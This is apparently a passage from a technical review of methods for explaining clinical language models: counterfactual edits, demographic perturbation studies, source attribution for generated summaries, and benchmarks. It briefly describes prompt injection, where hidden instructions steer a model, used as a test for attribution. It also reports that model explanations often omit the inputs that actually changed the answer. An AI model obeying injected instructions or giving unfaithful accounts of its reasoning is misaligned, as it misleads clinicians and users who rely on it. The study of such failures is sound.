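HotFlip, a method from 2018, replaces tokens instead. Testing every replacement directly would be very slow. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, a 2,000-token discharge summary allows about 60 million single replacements. HotFlip estimates all their effects from one backward pass:

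change in loss ≈ (gradient for the new token) − (gradient for the old token)

The loss measures the model's error on the original label, so a replacement that raises it pushes the model toward another output. To combine several replacements, HotFlip uses a beam search, which keeps a few of the best partial edits at each step. It doesn't check whether the result reads naturally.

CLOSS (2021) uses a masked language model, trained to fill in hidden words, to propose replacements that fit the context at each position. It then chooses among them using gradients and Shapley values. MiCE, as Madsen and colleagues describe it, hides the stretch of text with the largest gradients and uses a second language model to fill the gap with text that fits the opposite label. It repeats this until the classifier's output changes. In MiCE's experiments, hiding random words instead required more edits and produced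 less fluent text.

Other methods use only a language model to write the edits. Polyjuice uses a version of GPT-2 trained on pairs of original and edited sentences, and a user can request a type of edit, such as a negation. It doesn't use the classifier to write the edits, but a later filter can keep those that change the classifier's prediction most. FIZLE prompts a general-purpose model. In its "guided" version, the model first lists the words it rates as important and then edits as few of them as possible.

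McAleese and Keane compared these methods, except MiCE, on a BERT classifier. They used 1,000 texts from each of two general datasets, SST-2 (sentences from film reviews) and QNLI (deciding whether a sentence answers a question). GPT-4 Turbo wrote the FIZLE edits. The "flipped" columns give the share of edits that changed the classifier's output. Similarity is 1 for an unchanged text. Perplexity measures how unlikely the wording is under GPT-2, so lower values suggest more natural text.

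| Method | SST-2 flipped | QNLI flipped | SST-2 similarity | QNLI similarity | SST-2 perplexity | QNLI perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 653 | 132 |
| CLOSS | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 489 | 102 |
| Polyjuice | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 139 | 80 |
| FIZLE, simple | 0.88 | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 277 | 69 |
| FIZLE, guided | 0.85 | 0.26 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 312 | 80 |

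CLOSS, which can use the classifier's gradients, almost always changed the output. The language models wrote more natural text but often left the output unchanged, especially on QNLI. McAleese and Keane suggest combining the two approaches.

The scores don't show which method explains the classifier best. A flip counts as a success whether or not the correct answer changed, so some of CLOSS's successes may be adversarial examples. A sensible rewrite that doesn't change the output, like the "no heart failure" edit, counts as a failure but may reveal a weakness in the classifier. Perplexity measures fluency, not medical sense, so a sentence that prescribes furosemide for a broken wrist could score very well.

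### Two mentions, one edit

Deleting either mention of heart failure from the invented note leaves the probability at 0.88, but deleting both lowers it to 0.27 and the toy model drops the code. Deleting furosemide alone lowers it only to 0.73. The note has four lines, which allow four single deletions and six pairs. In a test of all ten, the two mentions of heart failure are the only pair whose deletion removes the code.

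A coder cannot tell from any of the single-word scores that the code remains when either mention is deleted but disappears when both are. This is true whether each mention scores 0, as with leave-one-out, or 1.5 points, as with Shapley values.

A program that deletes the most influential line at each step would have trouble with this note. It would first delete furosemide, the only line whose deletion alone lowers the probability, and no other single deletion would then have any effect. Madsen and colleagues criticize HotFlip for the same reason, expecting it to miss combined effects such as a double negative. If the program continued anyway, it might delete both heart failure lines as well and report three deletions. A final check that restores each deleted line in turn would fix this. With furosemide back in the note, the probability is 0.27 and the model still does not assign the code,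 so deleting furosemide was unnecessary.

A full discharge summary has too many possible combinations of deletions to try them all, so a more practical program would delete all mentions of a given diagnosis, drug or finding together.

The smallest edit also depends on the threshold. If the toy model assigned the code only at 0.8 or more, deleting the word "furosemide" would be enough to remove the code. The explanation would then include the shortcut but not the diagnosis, although the model's formula would be the same.

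Several edits can be equally small. Suppose another model scores a heart failure code as −3 + 2 (if the diagnosis is present) + 2 (if furosemide is present). A note that mentions each once gets a logit of 1 and a probability of 0.73. Deleting either mention lowers the probability to 0.27. A program that returns a single counterfactual might name only the diagnosis, and the coder would not learn that the code also depends on the drug. Returning all the smallest edits, or at least several different ones, would avoid this.

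### Edits that contradict the rest of the note

The parts of a clinical note depend on each other. After a program deletes both mentions of heart failure, the invented note still records an ejection fraction of 30% and a higher dose of furosemide, so it describes a patient who has a weak heart and takes a heart failure drug but has no diagnosis. The toy model cannot respond to this mismatch because its formula has no term for it. A trained network might respond to it, so a change in the network's output could come from either the missing diagnosis or the unusual combination of findings that remains.

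The editor could also change everything that follows from the diagnosis. A patient without heart failure would probably have a higher ejection fraction and no furosemide, so the edited note would omit the drug too. The toy model's logit would then fall from 2 to −2, a drop of 4 points, compared with 3 when only the diagnosis changes. Researchers who study causation call the 3-point drop a direct effect, which shows how much the model relies on the words "heart failure". They call the 4-point drop a total effect, which shows how much the model's output would change if the patient did not have the disease.

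Sometimes it isn't possible to hold the rest of the note fixed. *CausaLM* (Feder, Oved et al., 2021) describes a hypothetical classifier that reads a psychiatric note and decides whether a patient should stay in the hospital. The patient's condition leads the doctor to recommend a treatment, and the doctor then writes the note. If depression alone determines the recommendation, changing the depression while keeping the recommendation would make the note incoherent. If anxiety and suicidal thoughts also affect the recommendation, the effect of depression can be estimated, but the estimate will include depression's influence through the recommendation.

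### Separating the illness from the doctor's style

Feder and colleagues use an invented nursing note about a patient called Julie to show how a model could mistake a writing style for a sign of illness. The note describes her low mood, poor appetite and lack of energy at length and with repetition, but a shorter version could contain nearly all the same clinical information. If a doctor who writes this way also sees unusually many severely depressed patients, a model trained on those notes might learn to treat wordiness as a sign of depression. It would perform well on that doctor's patients but could fail on patients whose doctors write briefly.

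A small edit could not easily test for an effect of writing style. The researchers use word length as a rough indicator of style, but long words occur throughout the note, and replacing or deleting them would also change its medical content. Typical word length also differs between sections, with very short words in the vital signs, so an edit to word length would affect some sections more than others.

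Their method, CausaLM, therefore changes the model's internal representation of the text instead of the text itself. It gives a copy of BERT extra training designed to remove information about one concept, such as writing style, while keeping information about related concepts, such as the illness. The researchers then train a classifier on each version and compare the average predictions:

effect of the concept = sum over the possible outputs of |average probability with it − average probability without it|

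If removing information about style lowered the average probability of staying in the hospital from 0.70 to 0.60, the probability of release would rise from 0.30 to 0.40, and the effect would be 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2.

Feder and colleagues did not have access to clinical notes, so they tested CausaLM on the sentiment of reviews and the moods of people in short invented sentences. In one experiment, they trained models on data in which a concept was strongly linked to the label and tested them on data without that link. Removing the review's topic raised accuracy from 0.584 to 0.742, and removing gender raised it from 0.924 to 0.971, so the method had removed much of what the models had wrongly relied on.

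CausaLM is limited as an explanation of an existing hospital model because it compares two separately trained classifiers, the original and an altered version. Retraining a model after deleting words has the same weakness. CausaLM also requires someone to list in advance which concepts might influence each other. A doctor could help, but the estimate may be wrong if the list omits something important.

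### Asking a language model to change one concept

Feder and colleagues avoided editing text because the language models of the time could not reliably change one concept and leave the others alone. Two years later, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*, used ChatGPT to do this. The prompt names the concept to change and the related concepts to hold fixed. For example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" becomes "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter". The estimated effect of service on one prediction is then

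f(edited text) − f(original text)

and averaging over many texts estimates the effect on the model in general.

The editing instructions depend on how the concepts are related. They should hold fixed anything that influences both the concept and the rest of the text, such as the doctor's identity in Julie's case, which influences both the writing style and the type of patient. If the aim is to estimate the total effect, they should allow changes to anything that follows from the concept, as furosemide follows from heart failure.

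The researchers tested this on restaurant reviews for which people had already written edits changing the description of the food, service, ambiance or noise. They treated the effects of the human edits on five sentiment models as correct and measured how far each method's estimates were from them. ChatGPT's average error was 0.32 without examples in the prompt and 0.30 with three. A much smaller model trained on human edits did slightly better, at 0.28. Averaging the effects of ten edits reduced these errors to 0.29, 0.28 and 0.24, respectively.

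Instead of generating a new text, matching finds an existing one with the desired value of the concept and similar values for the other concepts. The best matching method had an error of 0.52, compared with 0.66 for a randomly chosen match, but could be up to 1,000 times faster than generating text. For a hospital, matching also has the advantage that both notes are real, so neither contains a contradiction introduced by editing, and it wouldn't require sending records to an outside company. The drawback is that two real patients always differ in more than one way.

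Gat and colleagues also prove that explanations based on approximate counterfactuals rank the effects of two concepts in the right order. A method that uses only observed data can rank them wrongly if an unobserved factor influences both the concepts and the text. The proof requires the model's average response to the edited texts to equal its response to a real change in the concept. A language model's edits might not meet that condition if they deleted a diagnosis but left its consequences in the note. The study included no edits to clinical text, where related facts are probably harder to keep consistent than in a restaurant review.

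### Changing a patient's gender, age or ethnicity

Researchers can also choose an edit in advance and measure its effect, whether or not it changes a decision. Van Aken, Herrmann and Löser (2021) did this in *What Do You See in this Patient?*, making versions of each of 9,829 MIMIC-III admission notes that differed only in the patient's gender, age or ethnicity. To change the gender, a program edited the description of the patient and all the pronouns.

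They tested three models that predict death in the hospital and the diagnoses at discharge. All three have the BERT architecture and received the same final training, but they differ in their earlier training. BioBERT learned from biomedical articles after general text, and CORe added clinical notes and case descriptions to that. PubMedBERT learned from biomedical articles alone. Their accuracy was similar, with an AUC for death of between 0.826 and 0.843. The table gives the average predicted probability of death for the same patients under each description:

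| Description in the note | BioBERT | CORe | PubMedBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| female | 0.119 | 0.239 | 0.335 |
| male | 0.121 | 0.245 | 0.333 |
| transgender | 0.117 | 0.229 | 0.326 |
| no ethnicity | 0.120 | 0.243 | 0.333 |
| White | 0.119 | 0.235 | 0.329 |
| African American | 0.116 | 0.239 | 0.329 |
| Hispanic | 0.118 | 0.237 | 0.331 |
| Asian | 0.118 | 0.238 | 0.330 |

All three models predicted a lower risk when the note described the patient as transgender than when it described the same patient as female or male. The training data contained only seven transgender patients. Mentioning any ethnicity lowered the predicted risk compared with mentioning none. These average differences are small, at most 0.016, but larger changes in opposite directions can cancel out in an average over thousands of patients.

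Age had a stronger and more varied effect. CORe's predicted risk of death closely followed the pattern in the training data, including its irregular peaks and dips. BioBERT's hardly changed with age until the note described a patient as over 90. The models also predicted a higher risk of heart rhythm disorders at 73 than at 74. Van Aken and colleagues attribute this to the models learning each age as a separate token rather than as a number on a scale. A highlight on "73" would look reasonable to a cardiologist but would not reveal this problem.

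For diagnoses, PubMedBERT was the most sensitive to gender and ethnicity. It assigned lower probabilities to most diagnoses for transgender patients, and higher probabilities to hypertension and drug abuse when the note described the patient as African American. CORe, and to a lesser extent BioBERT, assigned lower probabilities to many diagnoses for African American patients, so doctors who relied on these predictions could miss illnesses.

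The researchers conclude that the most accurate model, PubMedBERT, was especially sensitive to gender and ethnicity, but their evidence supports this only for predicting diagnoses, not deaths. CORe's average predicted risk of death varied by 0.016 across the gender descriptions and 0.008 across the ethnicity descriptions, compared with 0.009 and 0.004 for PubMedBERT. The evidence better supports the finding that models with similar accuracy can respond very differently to the same edit.

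Some of these responses may be medically sound. BioBERT, for example, lowered the probability of urinary tract disorders for men, who have fewer of them for anatomical reasons. Van Aken and colleagues therefore recommend involving medical professionals in deciding which effects to remove. Some of the responses to gender may also come from contradictions in the edited note, because automatically changing "female" to "male" could leave in a pregnancy or a hysterectomy.

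### Language models that write and answer their own edits

Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, applied both kinds of edit to models that generate text. They gave six language models 150 questions from MedQA, a collection based on the US medical licensing exam. In their test of counterfactual validity, each model answered a question, then received a different answer option as a target. It had to make the smallest realistic change to the case that would make the target correct, then answer the rewritten question.

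One question was about the loading dose of heparin, a drug that prevents clotting, for a 50 kg man. The correct answer was 60 × 50 × 0.5 = 1,500 units, and the target answer for the edited question was 3,000 units. MedGemma, Google's medical model, changed the man's weight to 100 kg and then answered 3,000, so the counterfactual was valid. In another case, the patient was a 24-year-old man with signs of an inflammatory bowel disease. GPT-4o mini changed the patient's sex to female, which was irrelevant to the target, and its answer stayed the same.

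Of the 900 attempts, 228 (25.3%) were valid. Among the 672 failures, 385 edits did not change the answer to the target and 175 changed too much of the case. In another 104, the model restated the target answer instead of changing the clinical facts, and 8 had formatting errors.

In a separate test, the researchers began each question with a description of the patient as male or female and White, Black or Hispanic. They compared the answers with those to the original question:

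| Model | Correct answers | Valid counterfactuals | Answers changed by a demographic description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 79.4% | 24.7% | 30.7% |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 71.9% | 10.7% | 48.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 81.6% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 82.9% | 25.3% | 31.3% |
| MedGemma 27B | 87.1% | 63.3% | 16.0% |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | 55.0% | 18.0% | 59.3% |

The counterfactual results support the claim that answering a question correctly and identifying what would change the answer are different abilities. DeepSeek's model answered more questions correctly than GPT-4o mini but produced fewer than half as many valid counterfactuals. The low rates are partly due to the test, because the target was the first option that differed from the model's answer, and some options may not be reachable by any small, realistic change. A failure could also mean either that the model wrote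 a poor edit or that it answered a good edit incorrectly.

The demographic results are much less reliable. The paper reports that 1,097 of 5,400 answers changed, or 20.3%, but the rates for the six models average 36.0%. Each model had the same number of comparisons, so the two figures should match, and the paper doesn't explain why they differ.

The models also ran at a temperature of 0.7, which adds randomness to their answers. Some answers would probably have changed if the researchers had asked the same question twice. They ran each question ten times but don't report how often the answers differed between runs, so readers can't separate the effect of the description from chance.

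The descriptions could contradict the case. When the program could not find the patient's age in the expected place, it used 45. One question about a 25-year-old woman with double vision therefore began with a description of a 45-year-old white male. MedGemma's answer to that question changed for four of the six descriptions. The researchers acknowledge that such conflicts prevent them from isolating the effects of race or sex.

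Automated judges assessed whether the edits were realistic and whether the explanations contained stereotypes. GPT-4o mini made most of the realism judgments and all of the stereotype judgments, including judgments of its own answers. It flagged 3,128 explanations for possible stereotypes, but 1,932 of these fell into a general "other" category, and no clinician checked any of them. Purkayastha and colleagues present the method as a way to find cases for clinicians to review, which is reasonable. None of the six models was among the strongest available in September 2026. Exam questions are also much shorter and tidier than patient records.

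### What a changed output proves

If a model always returns the same output for the same text, a change in output after a note is edited proves that the edit influenced the output. This is stronger evidence than an attention weight or an expert's approval, because it comes from the model's behavior. If the model samples its answers at random, drawing the same conclusion requires running both the original and the edited note repeatedly.

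The proof applies only to that edit in that note. If replacing "heart failure" with "liver failure" makes a trained model drop the code, the prediction may have depended on the removed words, or "liver" may have counted as evidence against heart disease. Testing "kidney failure" and a plain deletion as well would help distinguish these explanations. If all three edits lower the code's probability by about the same amount, the missing diagnosis is the likely cause.

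Even then, the edits would not show why the diagnosis mattered. A model that understood heart failure as a cardiologist does would drop the code after the "liver failure" edit, but so does the toy model, which only checks for two words. Changing "heart failure" to "cardiac failure" or "no heart failure" would distinguish the two models, because only the toy model would code both incorrectly. Further edits can rule out some explanations, but a model that passed every test could still be using a rule that none of the edits tested.

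The models predicted a lower risk of death when a note was edited to describe the patient as transgender. van Aken and colleagues suggest that the models learned this because the few transgender patients in the training data were relatively young. That may be right, but the edited notes still stated each patient's real age, so the models would have to be using the word "transgender" as a sign of youth even when the note described someone of 80. One way to test this would be to compare the drop in younger and older patients, but the paper reports only the average for all patients.

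## Linking generated summaries and answers to the record

A coding model returns one probability for each code, so a highlight has a single number to explain. A model that writes a summary or an answer chooses one token at a time, and each choice depends on the source text and on everything the model has already written:

p(token t | source text, tokens 1 to t − 1)

A summary of the invented heart failure note might begin, "The ejection fraction was 30%. The heart was pumping weakly." The first sentence depends on the note, but the model can write the second from the first without using the note again.

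A single sentence can also combine information from several notes. "Her doctors increased furosemide after an echocardiogram showed a weak heart" needs support from both a medication record and a scan report, because neither covers the whole sentence.

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes contributive attribution, which finds the passages that caused a model to write a statement, from corroborative attribution, which finds passages that support it. If a note rules out pneumonia but the summary reports it, a contributive method should point to the line that the model misread, while a corroborative method should find nothing. A clinician checking a summary mainly needs to know whether the record supports each sentence, while a developer tracing an error needs to find its cause.

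### Attention while the model writes

*Generating Medical Assessments Using a Neural Network Model* (Hu, Bajracharya and Yu, 2020) describes N2MAG, an early clinical system that used attention to link each generated word to the note. The model, trained on 233,470 outpatient notes, wrote the assessment (the part of a note that gives the diagnoses) from the earlier parts. For each new word, it computed attention weights over the note's header, which includes the reason for the visit, and used the result to compute a second set of weights over the rest of the text.

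N2MAG could also copy words directly from the note:

p(word) = g × p_vocabulary(word) + (1 − g) × (total attention on that word in the note)

The model computes g, a number between 0 and 1, at each step. If g is 0.2 and the attention on "metacarpal" adds up to 0.5, copying contributes 0.4 to the probability of writing "metacarpal". For copied words, attention is therefore part of the output calculation, a closer connection than in CAML. Attention on any other word affects the output only indirectly.

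Hu and colleagues claimed "excellent interpretability" on the basis of one example. The model had written "healing" about a man recovering from a hand fracture, with high attention on "well healed externally", "has exhibited bony healing" and "very closely". They took all three phrases as signs of recovery, but "very closely" describes how the man had been working with his hand therapist. Hu and colleagues did not remove any of the phrases to see whether the model would still write "healing".

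The system also made severe errors. For an 87-year-old woman with urinary incontinence, it wrote that she had an obstruction caused by an enlarged prostate. An explanation of that sentence would have been more useful than the one for "healing", but the paper doesn't include it.

Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at Oracle Health AI, apply the same idea to current language models in *From Attribution to Abstention*. Their method, ClinTrace, averages the attention weights over all layers and heads. It assigns each generated token to the source sentence that receives the most attention, then links each generated sentence to every source sentence to which enough of its tokens are assigned.

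The links matched reference links with an F1 of over 92% on radiology reports and 88% on conversations between doctors and patients. This is good evidence that averaged attention can find relevant sentences in short clinical texts. It is weaker evidence that those sentences influenced the output, which would need a removal test.

ClinTrace also gives each generated sentence a groundedness score, which is high when the sentence's tokens concentrate their attention on particular source sentences. The score separated supported from unsupported sentences moderately well for HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, a medical model (AUC 0.77), but not much better than chance for the general-purpose Qwen3-8B (0.59). Yan and colleagues attribute the difference to medical training, but a comparison of two models cannot rule out other causes.

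Withholding the 20% of the medical model's output with the lowest scores raised the supported share from 61.7% to 72.6%. If those percentages count sentences, 100 sentences would include about 38 unsupported ones. The system would withhold about 16 of these and 4 supported sentences, so the clinician would still see about 22 unsupported sentences among the remaining 80. A supported sentence can also score low, since one that correctly combines several notes may spread its attention across all of them.

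### Removing passages and measuring the change

ContextCite measures influence directly. It removes parts of the source text and recalculates the probability that the model would write the same sentence. The earlier part of the response stays in place, so the method measures

p(sentence | remaining source text, question, response so far)

Cohen-Wang and colleagues usually divide the source into sentences. They make 32 altered copies, each keeping every sentence with a probability of one half, and run the model on each copy. They then fit a linear surrogate, a simple formula that predicts how the model responds to removals:

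ln(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2 + … + w_d v_d

The left side is the logit of the sentence's probability. As in LIME, each v records whether the copy keeps that source sentence (1) or not (0), and the fitted weight w is the sentence's score. Unlike LIME, ContextCite gives no extra importance to copies that resemble the original. The fitting procedure, LASSO, chooses the weights that minimize

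average squared error + λ × (|w_1| + |w_2| + … + |w_d|)

The penalty sets most weights to 0, which suits generated text because a statement typically depends on only a few source sentences. This sparsity is also why 32 runs can be enough for a source of 98 sentences, as in one of the paper's examples. The number of runs needed grows in proportion to the number of influential sentences, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences.

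For a small example, suppose a model writes, "Her doctors increased furosemide because of heart failure." The record has three passages:

- A: "short of breath from heart failure"
- B: "furosemide increased"
- C: "lives with her daughter"

With invented probabilities, removing passages might give these results:

| Passages kept (C makes no difference) | Probability of the sentence | Logit |
|---|---|---|
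| A and B | 0.73 | 1 |
| A only | 0.27 | −1 |
| B only | 0.12 | −2 |
| neither | 0.02 | −4 |

The formula −4 + 3A + 2B + 0C fits every row exactly, so the scores are 3 for the diagnosis, 2 for the drug and 0 for the daughter. The LASSO penalty would shrink the first two slightly. The sentence combines the diagnosis and drug passages, which are the two with nonzero scores.

Now suppose passage C instead reads "discharge diagnosis: heart failure", and either mention of the diagnosis is enough to add the 3 points. A linear fit to all eight combinations, without the penalty, gives 1.5 to each mention and 2 to furosemide. Furosemide now ranks first, even though the diagnosis as a whole matters more. The fit also predicts that removing passage A alone would lower the logit by 1.5, but removing it would actually have no effect.

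Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect this problem whenever several sources contain the same information. They suggest testing the formula on a few removals not used to fit it, which would expose the error. ContextCite also allows a source to be any set of tokens, so one source could cover every mention of a diagnosis.

ContextCite was tested on questions about Wikipedia articles, questions that require several documents, and summaries of news stories. With 32 runs, it matched or outperformed attention, gradients, text similarity and leave-one-out. Averaged attention did nearly as well as ContextCite for Llama-3-8B but much worse for Phi-3-mini.

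Like LIME, ContextCite has an advantage in comparisons that score methods by removing text. The prompt injection experiments are a better test. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a document to control the model's response, so when an attack succeeds, the researchers know which text caused the response. ContextCite ranked that text first more than 95% of the time. None of the experiments used clinical records.

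The method can miss the source of a sentence that can be inferred from an earlier one. If a response reads, "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old," removing the date of birth from the source may barely change the probability of the second sentence, because the first still gives the year. Scoring the two sentences together should recover the link to the source, but it would not show which sentence depended on it.

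Removing a sentence can also change the meaning of the next one. If a note says, "The liver looked normal. The scan showed a lung nodule. It was biopsied," deleting the middle sentence makes "it" refer to the liver. A passage can also support a statement yet score near 0 because the model had already learned the fact in training. In that case, a low score is weak evidence about whether the statement is correct.

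Cohen-Wang and colleagues estimate that the method takes 32 times as much computation as generating the response. The runs can happen in parallel, and one set works for every sentence in a summary. A clinician could also request links only for a doubtful summary. But the method needs the probability that the model assigns to a given piece of text, which a commercial product may not provide.

### Learning which attention heads to trust

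Most of this cost can be paid in advance. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, describe AT2, a method that learns from removals how much each attention head reveals about influence. The score of a source passage is

score = sum over all heads of (head's coefficient × attention from the generated sentence to the passage)

The developer removes random parts of the source in many training examples, records the effect on the output, and then fits the coefficients so that the scores predict those effects as well as possible. After that, AT2 needs only the attention weights and the coefficients to score a new sentence.

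Suppose one head puts 0.6 of its attention on the furosemide record and 0.1 on the clinic note, while another puts 0.1 and 0.7. Averaging the heads gives 0.35 for the record and 0.40 for the note, so the note ranks first. If removals in the training examples have shown that the first head is far more informative, AT2 might give the heads coefficients of 5 and 0.5. The record then scores 3.05 and the note 0.85, so the record ranks first.

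Training AT2 used 2,000 examples with 32 removals each, or 64,000 runs of the model. Once trained, it scored a response from Llama-3.1-8B in less than half the time of a single run. AT2 performed about as well as fitting a separate formula to many removals for each response, and consistently better than averaged attention or gradients. Coefficients learned from a general collection of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself, which is promising for hospitals with few suitable training examples, but the tests did not include clinical text.

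Like ContextCite, AT2 predicts the effect of removing several passages by adding up their scores, so it has the same weakness with repeated information. It also requires access to the model's attention weights, and a hospital that changed models would have to relearn the coefficients.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also applied AT2 to a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, scoring the sentences of that reasoning along with the source text. In a clinical setting, this could show that an answer depended heavily on one sentence of the reasoning, but a reviewer would still have to trace that sentence back to the record.

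### Quotations from the record

A language model can also supply its own links by quoting the passages that support its output. *From Documents to Spans* trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 to write each supporting passage and then the matching ICD code. On records from MDACE, 98.9% of its quotations appeared word for word in the source text, and 74.5% overlapped an evidence span marked by an expert.

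A single shared token was enough to count as an overlap. A stricter measure is the number of tokens shared by the quotation and the expert span, divided by the number that appear in either. If the model quotes "acute systolic heart failure" and the expert marked "heart failure", the score is 2/4, or 0.5. Only 54.2% scored above 0.5.

A version of the model trained only on full documents, without the additional short passages, quoted slightly more accurately (99.3%), but its quotations overlapped the expert spans less often (67.1%). Quotation accuracy is therefore a poor measure of whether a model has chosen the right passage.

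A word-for-word match proves that the passage exists, but not that it supports the code, since "heart failure" also occurs in "no evidence of heart failure". A quotation can also fail to match for a trivial reason, as when the model wrote "Astha" for "Asthma". In another case, it turned "vtach/vfib arrest" into "ventricular fibrillation", which expands one abbreviation but leaves out the other abnormal heart rhythm and the cardiac arrest.

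The study doesn't remove quoted passages to test whether they influenced the codes. Training on documents with both codes and quoted evidence, rather than codes alone, raised micro-F1 from 36.8% to 43.9%. Learning to quote therefore seems to help the model assign codes, but this doesn't show that any particular code depended on its quotation.

Because the model writes the quotation before the code, the code could depend on the quotation, on the original passage or on other parts of the record. To help separate these possibilities, a developer could delete the passage from the record but leave the quotation in the model's output, then run the model from that point. A second run could keep the record intact and replace the quotation with an unrelated one, and a third could make both changes. If the code stayed the same in all three runs, the quotation would be a poor account of what produced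 the code.

### Testing the reasons a model gives

Models often explain an answer in their own words. A removal test is difficult to apply to such an explanation because its words may not appear in the source. Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, instead insert words into the input until the model's answer changes, then check whether the new explanation mentions any of them. If it doesn't, they count the explanation as unfaithful.

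In one example, a model had to decide whether a description of a man in a black suit confirmed the sentence "A tall person in a suit", contradicted it, or did neither. It first answered neither. After the researchers changed "suit" to "blue suit", the model correctly answered that the description contradicted the sentence. But its explanation was "A man is not a tall person," which didn't mention the color.

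The researchers tested versions of T5-base, a small language model, on three general datasets. The worst result was on a set of commonsense questions, where they found insertions that changed the answers to 67% of the questions. In 88% of those cases, the explanation left out the inserted words, so the test found an unfaithful explanation for 59% of all the questions. On the dataset that includes the suit example, the highest figure was 37%. The researchers checked 800 cases by hand and found no explanation that paraphrased the inserted words.

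These rates don't carry over to current models, which are far larger and write much longer explanations. The test also covers only answers that an insertion changed, so the rates don't estimate overall faithfulness. Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge that an insertion might redirect the model's attention to other words, which then produce the new answer.

Suppose a model reading a clinical note is unsure whether a patient with an ejection fraction of 40% has heart failure, but says yes after someone inserts "furosemide increased" into the note. Its explanation mentions only the ejection fraction. The explanation is incomplete, because the inserted phrase clearly affected the answer. But the phrase may have made the model give more weight to the ejection fraction, in which case the stated reason would be partly true.

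An explanation can also pass too easily by repeating most of the note, since it would then nearly always include the inserted words, whatever the model had relied on.

The demographic descriptions that Purkayastha and colleagues added to medical exam questions would be suitable insertions. Checking whether the explanations for changed answers mentioned the description would test the model's stated reasons.

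Atanasova and colleagues' second test resembles sufficiency. They build a new input from the reasons in the explanation and check whether the model gives the same answer. On a task where the model picks which of two sentences defies common sense, up to 40% of explanations failed. They could build such inputs only for tasks with a simple structure, and a clinical explanation that draws on several notes would be much harder to turn into an input.

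### How often the links support the text

Most clinical evaluations of links test whether the linked passage supports the generated sentence. ArchEHR-QA, a public benchmark built from MIMIC records, tests this for answers to patients' questions about their hospital stay. *A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs related to Clinical Course* (2025) describes the original 134 cases, each with a note excerpt, labels showing which sentences are relevant, and an answer written by a clinician. It also tested three open-weight language models and found substantial room for improvement.

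The 2026 edition of ArchEHR-QA has 167 cases, according to *Yale-DM-Lab at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026). One task is to find the smallest set of note sentences that supports an answer. *UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026) describes another, in which a system must link each sentence of a given answer to the note sentences that support it. Because a clinician wrote those answers, a system could score perfectly on this task and still give no information about how a model produces its own answers.

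*Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026) evaluates a system that searches the records of patients with myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, and writes answers that cite documents from them. Reviewers assessed 96 of the answers, judging whether the citations supported each answer separately from whether it was correct. Both judgments are needed because a correct answer can cite the wrong document, and a cited document can appear to support a wrong answer.

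When the citations were inadequate, the reviewers also tried to determine whether the system had retrieved the right document but misused it, failed to retrieve it, or faced a question that the record could not answer. Each problem needs a different fix. The sample deliberately contained equal numbers of answers that agreed and disagreed with the experts, although 77.8% agreed overall, so a raw support rate from the sample would not describe the system's typical performance. The two reviewers divided the answers between them, so their agreement cannot be measured.

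Judging support is harder when a summary sentence combines information from several notes. *TracSum* (2025), a benchmark for medical summaries with sentence-level citations, requires each cited sentence to support the summary on its own. This keeps irrelevant citations from passing because they appear alongside good ones. But a strict reading of the rule would reject both citations for "Her doctors increased furosemide after an echocardiogram showed a weak heart", even though the sentence needs both. A fairer check would split the sentence into two claims and look for support for each.

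Buyers should also check what a developer means by "source-grounded". *EHRSummarizer* (2026) uses the term for a system that instructs its model to summarize only the information supplied from the record. The paper proposes linking individual statements to that information in future versions, but presents no evidence that such links work.

### Facts with no sentence to link

A summary can have a correct link for every sentence and still leave out a serious diagnosis. Checking the links cannot reveal the omission, because the missing fact has no sentence to link. Finding omissions requires a list of facts that the summary should contain. *TracSum* makes this list by splitting a reference summary into single claims, then counts how many of them the generated summary includes.

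*Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (Dua, Wolff and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar approach to 200 MIMIC-III admissions. A general-purpose model, Llama-3.3-70B, and a medical one, Med42-v2-70B, each wrote a discharge summary from the earlier notes. Another language model split the generated and physician-written summaries into single facts, then checked whether the earlier notes supported each fact and whether the other summary included it.

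| | Llama-3.3-70B | Med42-v2-70B |
|---|---|---|
| facts in the generated summaries | 10,417 | 11,900 |
| of these, supported by the earlier notes | 6,814 (65.4%) | 7,560 (63.5%) |
| supported facts in the physicians' summaries | 6,301 | 6,301 |
| of these, missing from the generated summaries | 4,210 (66.8%) | 3,601 (57.1%) |

Both models left out more than half of the facts that the physicians had included and the notes supported. Length explains part of this, since the generated summaries averaged 52 and 60 facts per admission, compared with 168 for the physicians. But the models also included thousands of supported facts that the physicians had left out, so they selected different facts as well as fewer. Some of those additions may be useful, and some of the omissions may be unimportant.

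Only 18.8% of the 33,522 facts in the physicians' summaries had identifiable support in the earlier notes. Much of the rest could be discharge plans, conversations with the patient or conclusions that no one had written down before. A model given only the earlier notes could not be expected to reproduce them. Counting every missing fact as an omission would therefore make the models look much worse than they are.

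The support figures may be too low. When the researchers divided the notes into chunks, a fact counted as supported only if a single chunk fully supported it. A correct fact that combined information from two distant notes could therefore count as unsupported. The language model that judged support could also miss evidence that a clinician would recognize.

In everyday use, there is no physician's summary to compare with. ContextCite could partly substitute for one by listing the source passages whose removal had no measurable effect on any sentence in the generated summary. Most of a long record would appear on that list, since a summary should omit most of the record, and repeated facts could appear there even if the summary included them. Limiting the list to current diagnoses, medication changes and pending test results would make it short enough for a clinician to check.

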